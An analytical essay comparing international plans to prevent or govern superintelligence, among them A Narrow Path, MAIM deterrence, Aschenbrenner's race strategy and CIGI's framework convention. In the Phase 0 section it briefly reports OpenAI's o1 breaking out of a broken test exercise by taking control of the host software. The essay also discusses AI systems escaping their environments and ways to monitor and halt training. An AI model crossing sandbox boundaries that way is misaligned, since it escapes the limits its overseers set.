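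The rules set minimum levels for a bank's capital, the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do. The minimum for the safest kind of capital rose from 2% to 4.5% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, with a further buffer of 2.5%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs $7 billion to meet both requirements, up from $2 billion.

National regulators write the Basel Committee's rules into law and enforce them, and the committee reviews and grades their work. It has no inspectors in banks and no legal power over governments. The certification of countries that Trager and colleagues propose is similar. The Basel system also shows that international rules can cover private firms whose products are mostly digital. Critics of the nuclear model emphasise that AI is likewise developed by private firms and mostly digital.

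Enforcement is weak, however. In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and no formal penalty followed. American regulators had not put the final part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, into force by the end of 2025. The system survives this partly because banks want access to foreign markets and investors want familiar standards. A government that believed superintelligence would bring it a decisive advantage might care much less about market access or investors.

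Regulators had also allowed many large banks to calculate risk weights with their own models, and some produced figures so low that supervisors stopped trusting them. Under the 2017 agreement, a bank cannot use its own models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. AI companies now run many of the safety tests on their own systems, and an international standard could similarly limit how far their results may differ from an outside tester's.

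The regulation of smaller banks shows the risk of relying on size thresholds. In 2018 the US Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the authorities had to guarantee all its deposits to stop the panic spreading. They could still contain the damage after the bank had failed, but might not be able to do so if a compute threshold missed an uncontrollable AI system.

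## 2024: A Narrow Path and its three phases

In October 2024 ControlAI published A Narrow Path, a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Its three phases are Safety, Stability and Flourishing. Countries would first ban the most dangerous kinds of AI development, then build international institutions strong enough to keep the bans in place, and only then develop much more powerful AI under human control. Most of the plan's parts come from proposals that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and the plan's lead author, helped write a year earlier.

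### The forerunners of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a draft treaty modelled partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would ban developing, possessing or using any AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations (the "moratorium threshold"). Above a "danger threshold" of 10^21, developers would have to show that they followed safety rules, such as a requirement for outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they needed.

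Both thresholds were low. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time would cross the danger threshold in 29 days. A thousand such chips would cross the moratorium threshold in the same time. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved.

The ban would take effect before the means of verifying it were in place. Members would report their own large concentrations of chips, set up a hotline between leaders, and negotiate "in good faith" over inspections and an agency. In 1946 Gromyko proposed much the same sequence, which would have required the United States to destroy its bombs first. No country had a superintelligence to give up in 2023, so the imbalance was smaller, but American companies had the most to lose. Once established, the agency could lift the moratorium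 if it found "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft treaty therefore already followed the order of the later plan, with a ban first, then an institution, then development.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international laboratory be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Member states would make cloud computing companies block large training runs everywhere else, and would use export controls to keep advanced chips from countries that stayed out. The laboratory would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and try to make them provably safe. Its researchers would move slowly to more capable systems if they succeeded, and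 would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC with CERN and with ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. But CERN needs no law to protect its monopoly, because its collider is so expensive that nobody else has built one like it, whereas several companies have already paid for frontier AI. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 is a closer match because, like MAGIC, it would have taken dangerous work away from everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues also cite the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers at its peak, to show that a big project can keep secrets, but it is a poor example because Soviet spies learned so much from it.

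Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and that a membership broad enough to be fair might be too broad to be secure. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the moratorium.

Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, combined the compute cap and MAGIC with a third rule, that a company must give positive evidence of safety before it develops a powerful system. The paper criticised the "responsible scaling policies" that AI companies were beginning to adopt, under which a company tests its models and promises precautions if they show dangerous abilities. Miotti objected that such policies presume a system is safe until a test shows otherwise, although nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities to test for. Governments would also need an emergency "kill switch", and regulators would run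 drills to see how quickly they could halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

### Phase 0: preventing superintelligence for 20 years

*A Narrow Path* assumes that superintelligence threatens human extinction and considers what would be enough to prevent it. Miotti explained the reasoning in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024). The plan estimated that superintelligence could arrive in 3 to 15 years. The 20-year figure is partly a test of whether a set of measures would hold for that long. It is also a guess at how long governments need to build institutions and scientists need to lay foundations.

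Phase 0 has four conditions:

- No AI system improves other AI systems.
- No AI system can break out of its environment, such as the server where its developer runs it.
- No AI system is "unbounded", meaning that its developer cannot say in advance what it will and will not be able to do.
- No AI system has general intelligence high enough to reach superhuman levels.

The first two protect the rest, because a compute threshold means little if a system can redesign itself to need less compute or copy itself to a computer that no regulator knows about. Miotti's example of a partial breakout came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in September 2024. The testers gave o1 a hacking exercise that was accidentally broken. The model gained control of the software hosting the exercise, started a new environment there and solved the problem in it. It stayed on OpenAI's server but crossed a boundary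 that the testers had not meant it to cross.

Under the third condition, which borrows from engineering, ControlAI would require developers to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that their system will not use dangerous capabilities. An engineer can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before building it, and the developer of a program that reads cancer scans can be fairly sure that it will not hack a bank, but the developer of a general-purpose model can give no such assurance. Developers could choose how to make their case. A company might show that its model was not trained on any chemistry.

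*Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) calls the conditions costly and likely to be unpopular. Most of the argument has been about the ban on AI improving AI. ControlAI replied to critics that the ban covers only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand, so engineers could still use ordinary software to improve other software. Critics answered that the ban remains onerous because nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system, and they seem to be right. Miotti wanted to stop GPT-4 from giving considerable help with GPT-5, but in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies. A government that adopted the ban now would have to end an established practice, which is harder than forbidding a future one.

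ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments, sets out how Phase 0 could become national law. Each country would turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any training run above 10^25 operations. A data centre or cloud provider would need a compute licence if its chips could together perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which about 100 advanced chips can do. Holders of a compute licence would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were. Products built on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be granted automatically if they added no significant capabilities.

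The four prohibitions would apply below these thresholds too. A regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges, and a safety board could order a shutdown. One reader of the plan worried that a company might hesitate to use an expensive kill switch on its own product, and the board's power to order a shutdown addresses that concern.

Better algorithms could produce a dangerous system below any compute threshold, so A Narrow Path adds a second test. Governments would compare AI systems with human remote workers on the same tasks. A system that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed the threshold, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

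### Phase 1: making the bans last

Phase 1 is meant to keep a secret project or rivalry between states from undoing the bans. Nonproliferation comes first, because every additional country or group with a dangerous system adds another chance for something to go wrong and gives the countries that have accepted limits a reason to ask, in Miotti's words, "Why am I limiting myself?"

Miotti also uses nonproliferation to answer the charge that such a plan would need authoritarian control. OpenAI had argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence might require a global surveillance regime. Miotti thinks the surveillance would come from letting the technology spread, because once dangerous AI is in every home, governments can control it only by watching every home. Rules for a few large data centres would intrude much less, as long as dangerous systems still need them.

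An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor stocks of compute and check that each country enforced the safety conditions through its own licences. A separate Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), which Miotti describes as a kind of CERN for AI, would do research too risky for private companies. It would work under the kind of security used for military secrets and share results with member countries after proving them safe. GUARD is essentially the MAGIC laboratory moved to a later stage.

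GUARD is also the main reward for joining. The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked why a country like Nigeria would sign if its economy might grow faster outside the agreement. Miotti answered that superintelligence threatens Nigeria too, and that GUARD would give it a share of the benefits. Docker pointed out that powerful discoveries would often be dangerous, so Nigeria might never receive them. Miotti agreed that an AI system able to transform chemistry could also help somebody design a pathogen, and that GUARD might release some results only to member governments.

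To detect cheating, A Narrow Path borrows the idea of "breakout time" from nuclear policy, where it means how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. Miotti would limit the total computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. The time for a forbidden run is then

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (operations per second × share of useful work)

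A data centre just below the 10^17 licensing threshold, doing useful work 40% of the time, would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations. To go faster, its owner would have to smuggle in more chips, which inspectors could look for. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold every two years, as the estimates cited by Ho and colleagues suggest, after two years the same data centre could train an equally capable system in under ten months.

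An owner could also split the run between data centres. Eight centres working together perfectly could finish it in one year. Miotti replies that slow connections between sites make this inefficient, and that inspectors and sanctions would address the remaining risk. Chips that report what they are computing would be better still, but researchers were only building prototypes in 2024.

Miotti wants governments to act before those chips are ready, and expects the technology to follow once major powers decide on a policy. Until then, inspectors could visit in person and look for the heat and power use of large data centres. Baker had advised nearly the opposite, that the technical methods should be prepared first. Miotti is probably right that governments can start with crude methods, as SALT did, but only for limits that those methods can check. An inspector visiting a data centre cannot see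 whether one AI system is improving another.

When asked how the United States and China could agree, Miotti named three precedents: the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning. The convention is the weakest precedent, because the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. Miotti conceded that "sometimes there are defections" but stressed how rarely anyone has used biological weapons. That record is reassuring when a violation means a hidden stockpile, but much less so when a single successful violation could be irreversible. The cloning bans show that governments can forbid a technology early, although a cloned child would take two decades to grow up and would not threaten other countries' security in the meantime.

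The strongest part of Miotti's case for Phase 1 may be that if states do not agree to prevent superintelligence together, one of them will eventually have to force the others not to build it, including some that have nuclear weapons.

### Phase 2: a science of intelligence

In Phase 2, countries would develop "transformative AI", which could automate any work people choose to automate but would remain a tool under human control. ControlAI does not include superintelligence in this phase.

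Development would depend on a science of intelligence, which does not yet exist. Developers cannot use scaling laws to predict when a model will learn to write software as well as a professional or to manipulate people. Miotti compares the situation with the study of heat before thermometers, when people could put one hand in hot water and the other in cold and report that the two felt different. With a proper measure of intelligence, engineers could find the level at which AI becomes uncontrollable and stay well below it, as they build a bridge to hold more than its heaviest expected load.

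Miotti would start with practical measurements, having economists and computer scientists test whether a system can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. Many AI tests are sets of exam questions, which developers soon train their models to pass. Researchers would also write precise specifications of what a system must never do, and prove mathematically that at least its core parts obey them. Programmers have done this for some military helicopter software, at great expense. A proof might hold only under certain conditions, such as a fixed amount of compute and no internet connection.

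Docker doubted that theory has to come first. Engineers built steam engines and improved them after failures, and the theory followed. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti accepted this history but argued that engineers could learn this way only because people survived the failures. Factory owners can learn from an explosion, but a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody to learn from it. The builders of the first atomic bomb could calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere because they had a theory of nuclear physics. Even so, some later bombs were far more powerful than their designers expected.

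### Why the phases come in this order

ControlAI puts safety before stability because governments could spend years designing a commission while companies keep developing AI, and superintelligence might arrive first. The IAEA opened more than three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it, and the plan's earliest estimate for superintelligence is three years. A national ban needs only a national legislature. Miotti also thinks that in a race to superintelligence "the only winner is super intelligence," so a ban would benefit even a country acting alone.

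A government that fully believed this would lose nothing by stopping its own companies. A government that saw a one-in-ten chance of extinction and a much better chance of a decisive lead over its rivals might well race. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), judges that the United States and China were not concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Miotti has tried to persuade governments early. *Taking control* argued that they cannot wait until a danger is imminent when the technology advances exponentially, and in 2026 Miotti argued similarly against waiting for a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to alarm them.

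The phases are less distinct than their names imply, because Phase 0 also includes a treaty in which countries adopt the same prohibitions. Most of the mechanisms that would make governments comply come in Phase 1.

The claim that the bans would collapse without this machinery is about political feasibility, since few governments would restrain their companies for 20 years while rivals kept going. Gan's example gives the claim some support. In it, a pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring to at least one side after about 19 months, so an agreement meant to last 20 years would need far cheaper monitoring or far larger rewards.

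The case for leaving development until last rests on two preconditions. The first is a stable system. Transformative AI could be built without one, but this would be dangerous because the results could leak or set off a new race. The second is the ability to measure where AI becomes dangerous, without which no one can keep it just below that level.

The order of the phases is a problem because Phase 0 needs these measurements too. A regulator cannot cap general intelligence or judge a safety case without some way to predict what a system will do. Miotti wants governments to start measuring at once, so in practice part of Phase 2 has to begin in Phase 0. The benefits of development may also have to come, or at least be promised, earlier than planned. A commission that offered only prohibitions for its first decade, with no equivalent of the IAEA's help with reactors, might attract few members.

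### The red-teaming of June 2025

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which organises short AI safety research competitions, invited people to look for ways A Narrow Path could fail. One entrant asked how Phase 0 would work in China and found four weak assumptions.

The first concerned national regulators, which A Narrow Path relies on to be adequately independent of political decisions. In China, regulators follow the Party and the central government. In 2020, after Jack Ma, the founder of the financial company Ant Group, publicly criticised financial regulation, the securities regulator blocked the company's stock market flotation, with some encouragement from the central authorities. A regulator under pressure from a favoured AI company might repeatedly overlook under-reported training runs.

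The entrant suggested aiming for competence and transparency, and pointed to China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators inside Party-led ministries work alongside IAEA inspectors. This precedent is useful but limited, because China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which facilities the IAEA may inspect. An AI commission would need access to facilities that China would prefer to keep closed.

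Local officials are another obstacle. Beijing would sign the treaty, but provinces and cities would do much of the enforcing, and their leaders win promotion through growth and investment. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors. AI companies and data centres, like those factories, are now sources of local pride and income. One proposed remedy is central inspection. The other is equipment and training, which foreign experts could present as technical help while also using them to see more of what local officials do.

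Companies might also evade the thresholds. In the entrant's scenario, a Chinese laboratory trains several models just below the limit, partly on smuggled chips, passes an audit and then merges them into a much more capable system. How much capability merging would add is uncertain, but the entrant is right that internal controls are weak. A Narrow Path expects companies to run review boards and compliance training, but such bodies have little power in China's fiercely competitive technology industry. Regulators could require companies to save copies of a model throughout its training, and could check the training records against the compute used. The entrant also suggested using the Party committees that already exist inside many technology firms. That might work if the Party wanted the treaty to succeed, but it would not prevent cheating by the Party itself.

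The most serious criticism is that national leaders may not keep to the treaty. China has reasons to comply while it depends on foreign chips, but those reasons will weaken as it learns to make its own. States have often left arms control agreements that no longer suited them, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia with the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. ControlAI leaves most of its incentives against defection to Phase 1, when the treaty would already be in force. The entrant would put incentives in place from the start: access to advanced chips with built-in controls, a role in GUARD, early commitments to share benefits, and sanctions for countries that leave. The entrant also thought the United States and its AI companies might be the bigger obstacle, since those in the lead have little reason to let China catch up.

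Another entry reached a similar conclusion without focusing on China. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Gideon Daniel Giftson examined all six Phase 0 policies and found too few incentives to join, unfair licensing and no preparation for unforeseen shocks. A reviewer agreed about the incentives. Giftson proposed supervising chips from the factory onwards and halting the development of general AI systems until researchers have better tools to analyse them. He wrote that even these measures would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

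### Phase 0 in only some countries

Whether Phase 0 could last with partial membership depends mostly on which countries adopt it. If Britain passed the laws alone, it would create a regulator, train inspectors and test the licences, while American and Chinese companies carried on as before. Britain's work would still have some value as groundwork for a later agreement, as the IAEA's voluntary guidelines did before Chernobyl.

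If the United States acted alone, it would stop many of the leading projects and slow the others, because followers learn from leaders. But on Gan's figures, a rival six months behind would catch up in about a year, 19 years short of the target, and Congress would then watch it pull ahead. Controls on chip exports might delay this but make China less willing to join.

Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, concludes that any agreement must include both the United States and China, since leaving out either would restart the race. Wood compares a pause on superintelligence, roughly what Phase 0 provides, with giving one global body the exclusive right to build it. The usual argument for a single body is that a pause cannot last, because better hardware and software will eventually let many groups build superintelligence, so a careful team should build it first. Wood prefers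 to begin with the pause, because narrow AI could improve monitoring as fast as training methods improve, and because even a careful team might lose control. If the science of intelligence went well, countries could switch to the single body later, and if it went badly, they could pause all improvements to AI.

Phase 0 could therefore begin in one country, but it is unlikely to last 20 years without the other leading power. Moving the rewards and penalties forward, as the critics propose, looks necessary, though it blurs the line between the first two phases. A first agreement could combine a modest ban with a chip registry and guaranteed access to chips for members, leaving GUARD and the stricter inspections for later. China would then have a reason to sign before it could make enough advanced chips of its own, but the United States would have to relax the export controls it now uses to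 stay ahead.

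## 2024 and 2025: plans that begin with deterrence, a national lead or a framework agreement

A Narrow Path begins with a ban that is unlikely to last unless both Washington and Beijing accept it. Several other plans from 2024 and 2025 start from the suspicion that neither government will stop while it fears the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to win the race and then offer terms. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wanted rivals to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Boudreaux and colleagues, at RAND, thought a broad bargain would have to wait until the major powers saw a common interest in restraint. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, wanted governments to agree on aims quickly and add binding rules through separate protocols.

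### Winning a lead, then offering terms

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people until the company dismissed him in April 2024. He later founded an AI investment fund that managed over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University. His essay series Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, predicts that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that automated researchers would soon produce superintelligence.

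*The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with far better sensors and guided weapons defeated a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's lead of decades did.

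Aschenbrenner also sees a lead as the way to make AI safe. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety research and still be ahead, which it could not do with a two-month lead.

Aschenbrenner doubts that an early treaty would survive. When Washington and Moscow reduced their arsenals, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had cut to zero, the first to cheat could have dominated the other. He thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would be as fragile as an agreement on zero warheads. This is a good argument about strategic stability, and anyone who proposes a halt has to answer it.

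The United States would offer the terms once it was clearly winning. Close allies would join the project under an arrangement like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, by which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. A wider group of countries would get an offer modelled on Atoms for Peace and the NPT. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it against them. In return, those countries would give up their own projects and accept safety rules. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes a similar proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies shares the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support.

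These historical models offer the plan little support. Britain shared its research early, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, once the United States had the bomb and no longer needed British help. Atoms for Peace came after the American monopoly had ended, and the NPT came when the Soviet Union could already destroy the United States. The closest precedent for a leader offering benefits in return for restraint is the Baruch Plan, and Stalin continued his bomb program despite that offer.

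Aschenbrenner could answer that a few atomic bombs did not give the United States a decisive advantage in 1946, whereas superintelligence would leave a rival no choice. But a government that expects to be left with no choice has a strong reason to act before that happens. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make this kind of argument in their paper *The Manhattan Trap*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they used game theory to conclude that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. A country that started the race to protect itself would therefore end up less safe.

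*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's essays help to create the race they describe by persuading governments to treat AI as a contest for national survival. Deogin draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that states failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of humanity as a whole. It is hard to say how much difference the essays made, since the United States had already restricted chip sales to China in 2022.

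The winner of the race would also need a way around nuclear deterrence. If the loser could still destroy the winner's cities with missiles hidden at sea, winning would be worth much less, and there would be less reason to attack a rival's AI project.

### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject an American bid for monopoly because they expect rivals to sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They model Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike, so neither gains by striking.

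Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. The United States may be able to dominate China if the project succeeds, and China will suffer with everyone else if the developers lose control. Both outcomes threaten China's survival, so it has a reason to disable the project first. The United States would have the same reason if the positions were reversed. Each government can foresee the other's reaction, so it has less to gain from rushing to superintelligence.

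The development they most want to deter is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Even a tenfold increase in speed would fit a decade of progress into a year. A government that objected to a rival's project could respond in steps:

- spy on the project;
- sabotage it covertly, for instance by having hackers or insiders spoil a training run;
- attack its data centres or power supply openly with cyberweapons;
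- bomb the data centres;
- threaten assets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals can already do much of this, so a crude form of MAIM exists without any treaty. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke each response, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want governments to avoid fortifying data centres, and cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences under that treaty because a country that could shield itself might be tempted to strike first. Later, AI systems could inspect data centres and report only whether the sites complied, which would protect trade secrets.

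The plan therefore puts strategic stability before any agreed halt. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary moratorium because governments could not verify or enforce it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that few wary rivals would accept a halt until they could detect violations and stop them. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

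They also point out that MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government attacks a project before it is finished. They suggest that American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison.

### Detection, escalation and red lines

Deterrence requires governments to detect what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that observing a rival's AI progress is harder than the plan assumes. A government may miss a dangerous project, or misread the signs and attack a harmless one. A better training method is harder to notice than the first Soviet nuclear test, which released radioactive debris that American aircraft picked up within days.

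Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI companies is so lax that well-resourced governments can learn what the companies are doing. The first point reasonably explains how large projects could be located, but satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is serving customers or automating AI research. Relying on lax security is also awkward, because Hendrycks and Khoja want to keep dangerous models from terrorists and rogue states, and a company that protects its models better against thieves will be harder for foreign governments to spy on.

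Another dispute is over how much time rivals would have to respond. David Abecassis suggests that intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that better transparency would let governments set earlier limits. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney instead question whether the United States or China would gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one.

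The danger of escalation is harder to answer. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself, and that governments would be more likely to attack in panic if nobody had explained the steps in advance. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence.

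A race would probably invite sabotage even without announced threats, but announcing them may not make war less likely, since a government that has promised to act may find it hard to back down. The comparison with Iran is not very encouraging either, because inspectors lost track of much of its uranium after the bombing. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China both do.

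Sabotage may also be too mild a penalty. Rehman and colleagues argue that a country would lose roughly as much by halting its AI programme as it would in a successful attack. A determined government might as well continue and risk an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still be useful, because the country would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres and might choose less risky methods. Its rivals would also learn something about its intentions if it refused all transparency. On this account, MAIM would slow a determined country but not deter it.

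Critics also say that MAIM lacks red lines, meaning clear limits that would provoke an attack if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja name intelligence recursion as one, and argue that deterrence can work with vague limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. Courts also enforce vague standards, such as laws that require people to behave "reasonably".

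Both sides would notice a blackout, but the change from engineers using AI to AI doing the research alone could be gradual. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that an early, limited attack could itself show a rival that it has crossed a line. But they also say MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. An anonymous attack would be a poor warning, because engineers might mistake the failed training run for a technical fault and start again.

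### Protecting AI projects, or keeping them exposed

Two of the RAND critics have helped develop alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry that governments will race to develop human-level AI in the belief that the first country to succeed will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country confident that it could withstand a rival's breakthrough or an attack on its AI industry would have less reason to panic.

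The Cold War offers precedents both for protecting data centres and for leaving them exposed. Bombers on open airfields were a tempting target, and the superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack when they put missiles in submarines and hardened silos. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty deliberately kept cities vulnerable. Data centres resemble the submarines if they mainly help a country to survive and respond, and a missile shield if they could free their owner from the fear of retaliation. The same building could do either, which may be why experts draw opposite conclusions. Hatz reports that Baum and colleagues (2022) wanted to deter attacks on essential AI infrastructure by threatening retaliation, almost the reverse of MAIM.

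Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to produce cooperation, but stable deterrence may require some cooperative agreements first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries might have to act early against secret or fortified AI projects, for instance by prohibiting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. If countries began tracking all AI chips soon, a secret data centre would become much less likely. Spying is enough to start with, but both governments would have to guess what they had missed.

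A multi-state variant of MAIM would add an international organisation that concentrated most frontier compute in a few secure facilities and coordinated development there. Its decision-making would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority in 1952. The organisation could cut off a dangerous project's compute, and each member state would also keep the means to stop the project, through shared off switches and, in an extreme case, force. Britain, France and the European Union could form the first coalition without waiting for the United States and China.

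Letting every member stop a project guards against the organisation itself, or its host country, seizing power. The 1946 proposal to spread atomic plants among nations had a similar purpose, since no country could gain much by seizing the plants on its soil. But any one of a dozen governments could halt a project by mistake or as blackmail. The leading AI powers would also have to hand over much of their advantage. The coal and steel community is an encouraging precedent for former enemies, but West Germany had lost a war and wanted to regain its standing, and neither the United States nor China is in that position.

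### Mutual vulnerability as a precondition

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, trace the NPT to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability. Their sequence for AI would therefore start with mutual vulnerability and a shared understanding of stability, and a broad nonproliferation agreement would come later.

Their explanation fits the dates of the NPT, but mutual vulnerability may not have been the main cause. The superpowers also feared that many more countries would get nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and China tested one the following year. The two explanations can both be true, since mutual vulnerability made it easier for the superpowers to accept each other's arsenals, and the prospect of many more nuclear states gave them a shared reason to stop the spread. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons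 today, which Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes mostly to countries weighing the drawbacks and benefits of the bomb and deciding against it. If so, an AI agreement may face more resistance than the NPT did, because countries that expect large economic gains from AI have more reason to want it than most countries had to want the bomb.

Mutual vulnerability over AI could come from the threat of sabotage, from AI-enabled weapons, or from loss of control, which would endanger both countries whichever of them built the system. Countries with unequal AI capabilities could still share the danger of losing control, but both governments would have to believe in it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments signing such an agreement would consider the risk from AI comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. Kennedy reportedly put the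 chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. The paper supports its assumption with a 2023 statement on AI risk signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China. Signatures from scientists and company heads are some evidence of concern, but heads of government would have to make the agreement.

The greatest weakness of waiting for mutual vulnerability is that the danger has to arrive first. The superpowers became vulnerable to each other by building thousands of weapons, and they were lucky to survive. If the equivalent in AI is an uncontrollable system, governments might discover their shared interest too late to act on it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND paper that Boudreaux co-wrote, calls for something less demanding, a security architecture that keeps relations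 between competitors stable enough for governments to build the rest. Rivals could then make modest agreements before they fully agree on what AI stability means.

### Agreeing on aims, then adding rules

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sets out CIGI's alternative. A framework convention is a treaty that states common aims and procedures and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements, called protocols. CIGI's convention would have three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing global risks, and making legitimate decisions about whether and how to develop systems far more capable than people. Governments could write protocols on subjects such as access to AI, military uses and the concentration of power.

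The most urgent would be a protocol on public safety and security. It could sort AI into four levels of risk:

- low-risk AI would need no international regulation;
- higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards;
- very high-risk AI could exist only in a joint international laboratory;
- nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures were available.

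A political council would make the main decisions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would set standards and monitor countries, and a separate body would settle disputes. A core group of countries could start without the rest, but every country would eventually have to follow the safety rules.

The ozone treaties show how well this order can work. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed them to little more than research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. By September 1987 governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in the chemicals responsible. The convention gave them a forum in which to respond quickly, much as earlier guidelines helped after Chernobyl. It also helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop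 substitutes.

Climate diplomacy is the discouraging case. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding targets for richer countries in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol and global emissions kept rising. AI, like ozone-damaging chemicals, has few leading producers, but a government that wants superintelligence for military power may not accept a substitute.

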